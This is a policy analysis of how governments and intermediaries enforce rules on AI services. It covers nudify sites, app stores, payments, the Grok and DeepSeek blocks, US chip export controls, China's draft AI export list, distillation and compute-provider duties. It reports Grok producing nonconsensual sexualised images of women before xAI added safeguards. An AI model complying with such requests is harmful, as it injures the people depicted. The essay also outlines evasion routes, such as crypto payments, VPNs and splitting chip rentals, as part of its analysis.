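By June 2025, ten websites that created nonconsensual deepfake pornography were offline or no longer accessible in California. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025) says some domain registrars and registries had been willing to help take sites down. One defendant, Briver, agreed to pay $100,000 and never run such a site again.

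Progress has been slower since. When Mantzarlis (2026) interviewed Chiu in February for *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, 11 sites had closed. The city had served eight defendants and settled with two. It expected to win by default against at least three others and was still trying to serve one. A default judgment against a company abroad will be hard to collect, but it may persuade more registrars to act.

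Chiu said that the 11 sites had shut down "at least in California". An operator can satisfy a Californian court by blocking visitors from California while still serving everyone else, which leaves students in other countries unprotected.

### App stores and advertising

Apple and Google can remove apps that break their rules, and both ban apps that make sexual images of people without consent. They have enforced this ban inconsistently. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* reports that Google deleted three apps after journalists pointed them out, while Apple didn't respond about three related ones. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned none in June.

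The following month Chiu's office found 13 more. It sent cease-and-desist letters demanding that Apple remove eight apps and Google five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026). Either the stores had missed these apps earlier, or the apps had been added or had changed their descriptions since. A regulator anywhere that Apple and Google do business can send such a letter, so the app stores are one of the few layers where small countries can act. But removing an app doesn't shut down the service. After both stores dropped ClothOff, people kept using it through its website and a bot on the messaging app Telegram.

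In June 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind a network of nudify services called CrushAI. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, had documented thousands of CrushAI ads on Meta's platforms. Meta said Joy Timeline kept finding ways around its ad review, and it asked the court to stop the company from advertising on those platforms. CrushAI's websites would stay online even if Meta won everything it asked for.

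Suing one advertiser leaves others free to keep running ads. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* counted at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Facebook and Instagram after 10 September 2025, which was three months after Meta sued one such advertiser. Meta earns money from each ad it fails to catch, so such a lawsuit is a poor substitute for better checks.

Few people reach these sites by clicking on ads. The ten busiest sites in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey had 161 million visits from December 2025 to February 2026. About 52% of these came from people who went straight to the site, 25% from unpaid search results, 3.6% from social media and 2.7% from display ads. Some direct visitors probably first heard of the site from an ad. Still, search engines could reduce traffic more by dropping these sites from their results than advertising networks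 could by dropping their ads.

### Payments and the case of Civitai

A nudify service depends on paying customers, so cutting off its card payments should reduce its income. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found Square's name or software on 39 of the 181 nudify sites it examined, Stripe's on about 25 and PayPal's on 20, though it didn't confirm that those companies were processing the payments. On the sites it studied more closely, a "pay by card" button often led to a cryptocurrency exchange, so the bank may see only an ordinary purchase of cryptocurrency.

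One site with more than a million visitors a month accepted 12 cryptocurrencies. It also recruited "dealers", who used their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo to collect customers' money and pass it on. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people buy inside Telegram through Apple's or Google's payment system. So Apple and Google may help to fund services that their app stores forbid.

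Payment pressure worked better on Civitai, an American site where people share image models and small add-on files that adapt them. Some of these files let a model reproduce a particular person's face, and researchers have found nearly 35,000 of them online. Civitai was a business that wanted to accept cards, and in spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, it banned models of real people. Its card processor withdrew anyway, and Civitai turned to cryptocurrency. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) cites this switch as a typical adaptation.

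The banned models remained available because users had downloaded more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, a much larger model-sharing site, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Payment companies could change what Civitai offered, but they could not stop users who already had the files from giving them away.

### Traffic before and after

The 16 sites that San Francisco originally sued had 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, about 33 million a month, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. There is no matching count for those sites afterwards, but other figures suggest that customers found alternatives. Ten leading services that Indicator tracks had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier, even though San Francisco had announced site closures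 and Meta had sued CrushAI in between. ClothOff's main address had 1.98 million visits that month, more than double its monthly average from the previous December to May.

ClothOff might have grown even faster if the app stores hadn't removed it, and it may have picked up customers from sites that closed. The figures also come from web traffic estimates, which don't count use through Telegram. Still, the figures suggest that enforcement had not made these services much harder to find.

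Revenue is even harder to measure. One service says it has paid more than $2.6 million to affiliates, who earn commissions of up to 40% on spending by customers they refer. If that's true, those customers alone spent at least $6.5 million. Briver's $100,000 penalty looks small next to that, though Briver may have been a much smaller business.

The most careful before-and-after study concerns sites that publish deepfake pornography. MrDeepfakes, which had about 650,000 users, closed in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro examined whether people then posted fewer deepfakes on three other forums. For each forum, they used activity in other kinds of pornography to predict how many deepfakes people would have posted if neither event had happened. The number posted was at or above the prediction on all three,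 and the increases lasted.

Their conclusion that the activity moved instead of shrinking is plausible but goes a little beyond the evidence. They didn't measure total activity, so the other forums could have gained less than MrDeepfakes lost. On one forum, the rise had begun before the closure. AI image tools also improved during 2025, which would increase the number of fakes without affecting other pornography, so the prediction may be too low. But MrDeepfakes was smaller than it seemed. Earlier researchers had counted about 49,000 posts there, while one surviving forum had more than 100,000 in its section for fakes alone. Even if all of MrDeepfakes' contributors had stopped posting, most of the material would still have been online.

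### Laws against the tools themselves

Lawmakers have started to ban the generators directly. The EU amended its AI Act to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people without their consent. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported in August that the prohibition would apply from 2 December 2026. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, the Act's highest penalty.

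Those fines won't deter a company that authorities can't locate. But the ban gives European authorities a clearer legal basis for approaching intermediaries. EU product law already lets national authorities restrict access to a website if its product poses a serious risk and nothing else works. Many of those authorities may not be ready. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would be the contact point for enforcing the Act.

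Minnesota's law forbidding companies to offer "nudify" apps and websites took effect on 1 August 2026, with fines of up to $500,000 for each violation. xAI, the maker of Grok, had sued to block it a few days earlier. *Judge refuses xAI's request to stop a Minnesota law banning 'nudify' apps* (Moon, 2026) reports that a federal judge immediately turned down the company's first request. He refused a longer-lasting order on 4 September. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) notes that the Trump administration had backed xAI, and quotes the judge on the "undisputed harm" the technology causes. The ruling keeps the law in force while the case continues but doesn't settle whether it is constitutional.

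Minnesota's new nudification law may not be constitutional. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026), which is critical of xAI's founder, Elon Musk, argues that the law restricts far more speech than necessary. It contrasts the law with an older Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which survived in court because legislators had written it narrowly. The new law applies even if the person in the picture consented, and its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, according to Masnick and Moody (2026), in *nudification*, so it could cover a model who edits her own swimwear photos. A narrower law would still address nearly all the harm, which comes from images made without consent.

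The law also works best against a company like xAI, which has American assets and can't easily ignore a fine. Minnesota would have as much trouble collecting from ClothOff as the girl in New Jersey does, so it would still have to go to the intermediaries.

### Blocking DeepSeek and Grok

A country can also order its own internet providers to block a service, but how quickly it can do so depends on its law. Italy's data protection authority had no power to order a block in January 2025, when DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. DeepSeek changed little until the end of the year, when it agreed to show the warnings that Italy's competition authority wanted.

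South Korea got more from DeepSeek with less confrontation. Its privacy regulator recommended a pause in February 2025, and DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app while it worked to comply with Korean law. The app returned in April with a revised privacy policy. It's hard to say why DeepSeek was more cooperative there, but the regulator had offered it a clear way to resume downloads.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 because people were using it to make sexual images, and Malaysia followed the next day. Blocking was the quickest route because both governments could instruct internet providers without a long court case. Despite the blocks, people could still reach Grok through X or by using a connection that appeared to come from another country.

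xAI had already limited the image tools to paying users on 9 January, and on 14 January it added safeguards against undressing people. Malaysia restored access later that month and Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X had explained its new measures. The blocks may have helped, but xAI was also under pressure from much larger markets, and its first change came before either block.

Part of that pressure came from Ofcom, which had opened its formal investigation into X on 12 January, two days before xAI added the safeguards. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept investigating whether X had broken the law in the weeks before. The safeguards were the main practical result, and they came long before Ofcom could have reached a decision. X has staff and advertisers in the UK, so it had more reason than 4chan to worry about the decision.

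The restrictions seem to have worked. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 428,000 posts on X from November to the end of March that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most of them, at least 214,000, dated from roughly the two weeks before 11 January, compared with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Grok also appeared to have stopped complying. Some people may have lost interest, and many of the old images were still on X in late March. But no seizure or block of an anonymous nudify service has produced a comparable drop. The difference is probably that xAI is a company that can change its own model and has a business to protect.

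### Lawful material and decisions without a court

Cutting off a service almost always blocks some lawful material too. The loss is small for a site that only generates fake nude images of people, but much larger for Grok or DeepSeek, whose users mostly ask ordinary questions. Indonesians who used Grok to practise English lost access to it because of what other people had done with its image tool.

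Blocking can also affect unrelated sites. Ten of the nudify domains in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's survey shared one IP address at Vercel, a large hosting company. An internet provider that blocked that address could also block other customers' sites that shared it. Blocking by domain name is more precise, but operators can easily buy a new one, and mistakes still happen. In October 2024, Italy's system for blocking pirated football matches blocked a domain name that Google Drive uses and cut off the service for several hours.

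The decisions that worked fastest often involved no judge. Nobody has publicly identified the provider that cut off MrDeepfakes, so it's unclear whether it feared the new law, was enforcing its own terms or was reacting to journalists. A payment company could use the same power against a lawful service that it finds embarrassing, and the service would have no right to a hearing or an explanation. Court orders offer more protection, but the judge in the CFAKE case heard only from the government before signing the warrant, and the owner could object only after losing the addresses.

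The Institute for Strategic Dialogue suggests that intermediaries should coordinate, because an operator who loses one supplier can quickly move to another. This would make enforcement more effective, but it would also make mistakes more serious, because a service that every supplier drops at once may never recover. Coordination therefore seems reasonable for services that a court has found illegal, but hard to justify for those only under suspicion.

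Threatening to cut off a service is also a clumsy way to enforce rules about how companies develop AI. If a regulator threatened a cutoff to obtain a missing safety report, millions of lawful users could lose access, and the provider might reasonably doubt that the regulator would follow through.

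## Export controls on chips, remote computing and models

The US government can use export controls on advanced chips to put pressure on AI companies that have no office, customers or money in the United States. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best chips. A developer that loses several thousand of them may wait months for replacements, whereas a nudify service that loses its domain name can buy another the same day.

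### How a licence follows a chip

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the system. Whether an AI chip needs a licence depends on how powerful it is, where it is going, who will use it and what for.

BIS measures a chip's power mainly by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is roughly the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

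The user's home country matters as well as the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* notes that this applies even if the recipient is in another country, so a Chinese firm can't avoid the rule by having a Singapore subsidiary take delivery. The intended use, such as designing weapons, can also trigger the requirement.

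The licence requirement still applies after the first sale. If a Thai company lawfully buys chips and later sells them to a company in Shenzhen, that sale is a re-export, and the Thai company needs an American licence for it even though neither company is American.

Most of these chips were never in the United States, because Nvidia has them made in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule can still apply to them, because it extends American export law to certain goods made abroad if their makers used particular American technology, software or equipment. BIS has widened this approach several times, including in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024).

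This is a bold use of the power to prescribe, since the only link between the United States and a sale from Bangkok to Shenzhen may be the tools that a Taiwanese factory used. But the United States is much better placed to enforce its rule than Ofcom is to collect a fine from 4chan. It can block the Thai company's next order, and it can put the company on the Entity List, a register of foreign parties that generally can't receive American goods without a licence. Either measure could hurt a data centre operator that will need newer chips in two years, even if it owns nothing in America.

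### Renting instead of buying

For years, these rules stopped a Chinese company from buying a thousand H100s but not from renting them, because BIS had concluded in a 2009 legal opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export law. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, adds that BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014. An export meant sending hardware, software or controlled technology to someone abroad, which did not happen when a customer only sent instructions to a machine and got results back.

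Remote access to chips in another country is nearly as good for an AI developer as owning them. The developer can upload its data and code to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the weights. In one such arrangement, according to the New York Times, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor (coverage linked from The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

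### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau's press release, credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is very unusual for a BIS rule.

Legally, the rule still regulates chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness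 that something is highly probable, so suppliers can't protect themselves by not asking.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold for what counts as significant is 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s), either in one data centre or across several that share work as a single system. Training a model at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, those chips would take just over a year to do 10²⁵ calculations, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and more than ten years to do 10²⁶. So Chinese companies can still rent enough computing power abroad to run experiments or adapt an existing model, but not enough in one place to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

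The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

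Some hypothetical cases show how the parts fit together:

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian data centre buys 1,000 H100s to rent to a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because 15.8 million TPP is above the threshold |
| It rents the developer only 500 | No, unless linked data centres bring the total above the threshold |
| It bought 1,000 for local customers and now wants to rent them to the developer | Yes, because a change of use counts as well |
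| It rents 1,000 to a Chinese online shop for recommending products | No, because commercial recommender systems are exempt |
| A Malaysian company buys 1,000 for Malaysian customers | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company sends 1,000 to its own Malaysian data centre, for Malaysian customers | No, but the exporter must file reports |

A Chinese developer might try to rent 700 H100s from each of ten companies. That would work for serving a finished model to customers, because each copy runs separately. It would work much less well for training one large model. The chips would have to exchange data constantly, and data centres connected closely enough to do that may count as linked.

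Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". BIS is relying on its control of future supply, and may have less power over chips whose export it has already allowed. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable. A data centre that relied on the 2009 opinion would have a decent argument that it had done nothing wrong.

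The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, a lower standing in the export control system or new licence requirements. Malaysia has strong reason to heed this warning because it is trying to build a data-centre industry on American chips.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses its overseas computing entirely. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of the year, but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

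These are forecasts from unnamed people, made a week after the rule took effect. The Moonshot forecast depends on a complete cut-off, which the rule doesn't impose, since BIS will consider licence applications case by case. Z.AI was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at stopping it from learning from their models. On 23 November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, better design can make up for some of the missing chips.

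The effect on data centres is easier to see. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. Asian data centres have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones. An index of rental prices for Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. The fall is consistent with lower Chinese demand, though rental prices also fall for other reasons.

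### Smuggling and the will to stop it

A limit on rented chips matters less to a company that can get smuggled ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. The new rule lets a data centre rent less than 1/1,300 of that number to Chinese companies without a licence. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain, but even a tenth of those chips would be enough to train very capable models.

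The government hasn't always acted on its suspicions. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. According to reports cited by Rhodium, the Commerce Department paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and for months it kept Megaspeed off the Entity List despite pressure from the Treasury secretary and others. It listed Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on 23 November, after the story became a public scandal. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive during the scandal, but the board reinstated him the same day as the listings, NPR reported. He told a Senate hearing on 3 December that the company had complied with export controls, according to Newsweek. PBS News reported that Huang also testified that he now believes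 people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips.

Rhodium, a research company that studies China's economy, modelled how much enforcement matters. It compared the computing power installed in the United States with the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent. In its lenient scenario, Chinese companies can rent chips through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, the US government enforces the remote-access rule, stops smuggling and withdraws permission to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China.

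| American lead in computing power | 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient policy | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict policy | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement would more than triple the American lead in 2030 if Chinese factories struggle, but would increase it by only about two-thirds if they succeed. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because President Trump's advisers disagree and the administration worries about Chinese retaliation.

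### Bills before Congress

BIS can withdraw its own rule, as it has withdrawn others, so the controls would be harder to reverse if Congress put them in a statute, which only Congress can repeal. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over remote access, so the bureau would no longer have to present a rental as a transfer of chips. That would help BIS defend the November rule if a data centre challenged it in court.

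Another bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. On 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced.

### The American rule on model weights

A government that controls chip exports may also want to control exports of the models trained on those chips, but model weights are much harder to stop at a border. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a few ordinary hard drives. Copying it to another country over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes less than half an hour.

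The United States briefly planned to require licences for exporting some model weights. In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which included worldwide controls on chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning those whose developers haven't published the weights, if they were trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The requirement didn't cover open-weight models, since a licence can do little to restrict files that anyone can already download.

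Cloud companies would also have risked aiding an illegal export if a foreign customer trained a model on rented American machines and then moved the weights to its own country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that cloud companies were supposed to ask whether a customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence if one was needed.

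BIS never enforced these controls. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights, so American developers no longer need that licence to put a closed model on servers abroad. A company may still keep its weights secret for commercial reasons, but that doesn't give a government a say in where the model runs.

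### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would ban some exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the banned exports would include the core technology behind large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and behind agents that serve critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work.

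Other technologies would need a licence. In an October 2026 article for the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, Rong Zhihui writes that a model's core technology is restricted if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters or ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through a website, app or programming interface. For most foreign users, the omission of remote access matters more than what the draft covers. A bank in Frankfurt could keep using a closed Chinese model over the internet, but the developer might need a licence from Beijing to put a copy on the bank's own servers. Remote access is less convenient for the German government than a local copy, because a German court could give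 orders about the servers in Frankfurt but not about the ones in China.

The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong gives several examples. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is below the limit, with 1.6 trillion parameters, but ranks in the top ten. It is exempt because DeepSeek has published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use them. The published versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are exempt for the same reason, although both have more than two trillion parameters. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is about as large but closed, so it isn't exempt. A developer could therefore avoid the licence requirement by publishing its model, which seems an odd incentive for a law meant partly to prevent misuse. But Beijing could presumably tell a Chinese company not to publish, and Reuters reported in July that officials had discussed restricting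 overseas access to the most advanced models.

The consultation closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

China has already enforced its rules against a company that moved abroad. Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks, and in April 2026 they used China's foreign investment rules to order the parties to undo the deal. In August, Manus announced that it was independent again. There are no reports that Singapore objected to the sale. Manus and Meta complied with China's order even though Manus had already left, which suggests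 that moving a headquarters gives less protection than simple accounts of regulatory arbitrage imply.

### Open-weight models

Neither country's controls do much to restrict the use of a model that is already public. Running DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 1.6 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, and two eight-chip H200 servers together have about 2.3 terabytes. Their combined TPP is about 253,000, or 2% of the American threshold for remote access, so even a Chinese company could rent 47 such pairs in one data centre without a licence.

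Anyone else can host DeepSeek's model, including the operator of a nudify-style business who doesn't want to be found. A host can remove DeepSeek's safeguards. An order to DeepSeek wouldn't affect these copies, so a regulator would have to pursue each host separately.

Export controls on chips can still affect open-weight models before their release, because training them requires chips. If Moonshot takes twice as long to train each model, other people get new weights half as often. The largest models also need expensive hardware to run well, which limits how many hosts can offer them, though this limit weakens as chips improve and developers make models smaller.

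### Distillation

Developers can also copy a model's abilities without getting its weights. In distillation, a company sends a strong model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It needs only the access that every paying customer has. The exclusions that let ordinary services operate also leave distillation outside the controls. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server isn't an export if they can't download it, and China's draft also excludes programming interfaces.

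On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. A Chinese company that does so breaks its contract, but an American court may have trouble enforcing that contract in Beijing.

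Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States in July, Reuters reported in November. The technique is standard, but the complaint is that Chinese AI companies used it on a competitor's model against the competitor's terms. In October, China's commerce ministry said it firmly opposed American sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

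Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on distillation. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. One of the sources blamed Z.AI's delay partly on better safeguards at American companies, which is some evidence that distillation matters. The delay also shows that a private company can sometimes limit a foreign rival faster than a government can, since a company like OpenAI can close an account without going to court. But a determined customer can open other accounts or buy access through a reseller, so this works only while the company keeps checking for such workarounds.

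### Safer conduct or less computing power

The November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips, but it sets no safety requirements for those models. Even if the rule cut Moonshot's releases from two models a year to one, Moonshot would have no new duty to test that model. A company short of chips may well use fewer of them for safety tests.

The best safety argument for simply denying chips is that it could let the companies that still have them slow down. According to Rhodium, Anthropic and other supporters of strict controls reason that if AI that builds its own successors is dangerous enough to need speed limits, the United States can accept them only if China slows down too. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a leader with a bigger lead takes more precautions. But a real company could just as easily use a bigger lead to earn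 more money, so the argument works only if a second law makes American companies slow down, and Congress hasn't passed one.

BIS can also attach conditions to a licence, and it already does. In January 2026 it began to consider applications to sell H200 chips to China case by case. The rule, published in the Federal Register, requires that the buyer screen its customers and that an independent laboratory test every shipment before it leaves the United States. The applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia and several other countries. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* adds that the total computing power exported can't exceed half of what the supplier ships to American customers.

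The laboratory tests the chips to confirm that they are no more powerful than stated in the application. These conditions govern who uses the chips and how many there are. None of the conditions concerns what a model trained on the chips can do, but regulators could use the same procedure to add one that does.

### A hypothetical licence with safety conditions

Suppose a data centre in Johor applies to rent 4,000 H200s to a Chinese developer. Their combined TPP is about 63 million, more than five times the threshold. BIS grants the licence on these terms:

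- Before the developer releases any model trained on more than 10²⁵ operations, an independent laboratory must test whether it can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the developer must fix serious problems.
- The data centre must keep logs of how many chips each customer uses and for how long.
- Inspectors may visit twice a year, count the chips and read the logs.

At 40% of their peak speed, the 4,000 chips would take about 73 days to do 10²⁵ operations, or 7 million chip-hours. An inspector can see that much use in the logs without reading the developer's code. If one customer has used 7 million chip-hours and no model has gone to the laboratory, the inspector has reason to ask for an explanation. The data centre could falsify the logs, but the inspector can compare them with the number of chips and the electricity bill.

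The developer could cheat more effectively by doing 6 million chip-hours of training in Johor, downloading the half-finished weights and completing the work in China. BIS would have to write the condition to cover any model trained even partly on the licensed chips, and would then depend on the developer's honesty about what happened after the weights left Johor. A laboratory could compare the finished model with the one it tested, but only if the developer released the finished model publicly.

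Inspections require Malaysia's consent as well as the data centre's. Malaysia would probably agree, since BIS could otherwise refuse the licence, but might insist that Malaysian officials take part.

If the developer breaks the terms, BIS can end its access and refuse the data centre more chips. Suppose the safety conditions cost the developer $30 million a year, and using other chips would cost it $120 million a year more. The developer has a reason to comply if it thinks the chance of getting caught is above 25%. If better Chinese chips reduce the extra cost to $40 million, that chance has to be above 75%. Once the extra cost falls below $30 million, the developer does better to give up the licence, even if it would certainly be caught breaking the terms.

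So a licence can make a foreign company behave more safely, but only while the chips are worth more to the company than what it gives up by complying. Licences also suit some safety rules better than others, because BIS controls exports for reasons of national security and foreign policy. Those reasons fit a requirement to test whether models can help with cyberattacks or weapons, but BIS would be poorly suited to enforcing privacy law or deciding what a chatbot may tell a teenager.

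Most governments couldn't issue such a licence because they don't control the supply of chips. Italy, for example, would have to persuade the US government to include its concerns in an American licence. An American licence also does the least to constrain the developers of the most capable models, because they are American and mostly train on chips in the United States.

### Substitutes, lost sales and rivalry

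Jensen Huang and others in the industry argue that strict controls will push China to make its own chips sooner, and that it would be better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American ones. Rhodium projects the same fivefold American lead in 2030 under a strict policy with fast growth in Chinese production as under a lenient policy with slow growth. So even if strict controls were the whole reason for the faster growth, the United States would have the same lead in 2030 under either policy, and a larger one until then under the strict policy. For the controls to backfire by 2030, they would have to speed up Chinese production by more than Rhodium's fast-growth case allows.

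That seems unlikely, since Beijing has wanted to replace American chips for years and would probably still want to under a lenient policy. But the argument is stronger after 2030. If Chinese industry no longer needed Nvidia, BIS would have nothing to withhold, and licence conditions like the ones above would permanently stop working.

The rule costs companies sales, and much of that loss falls on people other than the Americans who make the rule. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore built capacity for Chinese customers whom they could lawfully serve at the time. Demand for AI computing is high enough that they will probably find other customers, and a 7% fall in rental prices is modest. But a data centre that has to replace one very large customer in 90 days may still lose a lot of money.

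The complaint that the controls serve American business is harder to dismiss. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies that lose access to chips, and American cloud companies can ship to Malaysia without the licence that their Malaysian competitors need. BIS can reasonably say that it finds American companies easier to supervise. It also exempted recommender systems, which a government mainly interested in hurting Chinese business would have had no reason to do. But suppose the US government adopted Rhodium's lenient scenario and let Chinese developers rent the same chips through American cloud companies, without any conditions on what they trained. That would be hard to describe as a safety measure, because the developers would have the computing power and the main difference would be who got paid for it.

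## Duties on clouds and data centres, on land, at sea and in orbit

The hypothetical licence for the Johor data centre depended on an operator (the company that runs a data centre or rents out its computers) that kept logs and could cut off its customer. A government could require the same of every data centre it has power over, without waiting for someone to apply for chips. An operator can end a customer's access within minutes, but a government has no comparable way to get chips back after they have been exported.

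*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) sets out a detailed design for such duties. It compares operators to banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and refuse some transactions. Operators should be easier to supervise than banks, since far fewer of them can host the training of a leading AI model.

### What the operator would do

Suppose a law requires developers to notify the government before they train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer asks to rent 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 150 days. Under a scheme like the one Heim and colleagues describe, the operator would:

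1. identify the customer, including the people who ultimately own or control it, and ask what it plans to run
2. withhold the chips until the developer shows that it has notified the government
3. record how many chips the developer uses and for how long, and compare this with the stated plan
4. report a large training run, or a mismatch, to the regulator
5. slow, limit or suspend the service if the regulator lawfully orders it

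Except in emergencies, a regulator or court should decide on suspensions, not the operators themselves. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computers to AI developers and also sell AI models, so they may want to keep a customer or harm a competitor.

Suspension can also shut down services the regulator didn't mean to stop. Operators can easily close a whole account, but Heim and colleagues found that operators couldn't stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. If the same account ran a chatbot that hospitals relied on, the hospitals would lose it too. Slowing the service or taking away some of the chips would do less damage while the regulator investigated.

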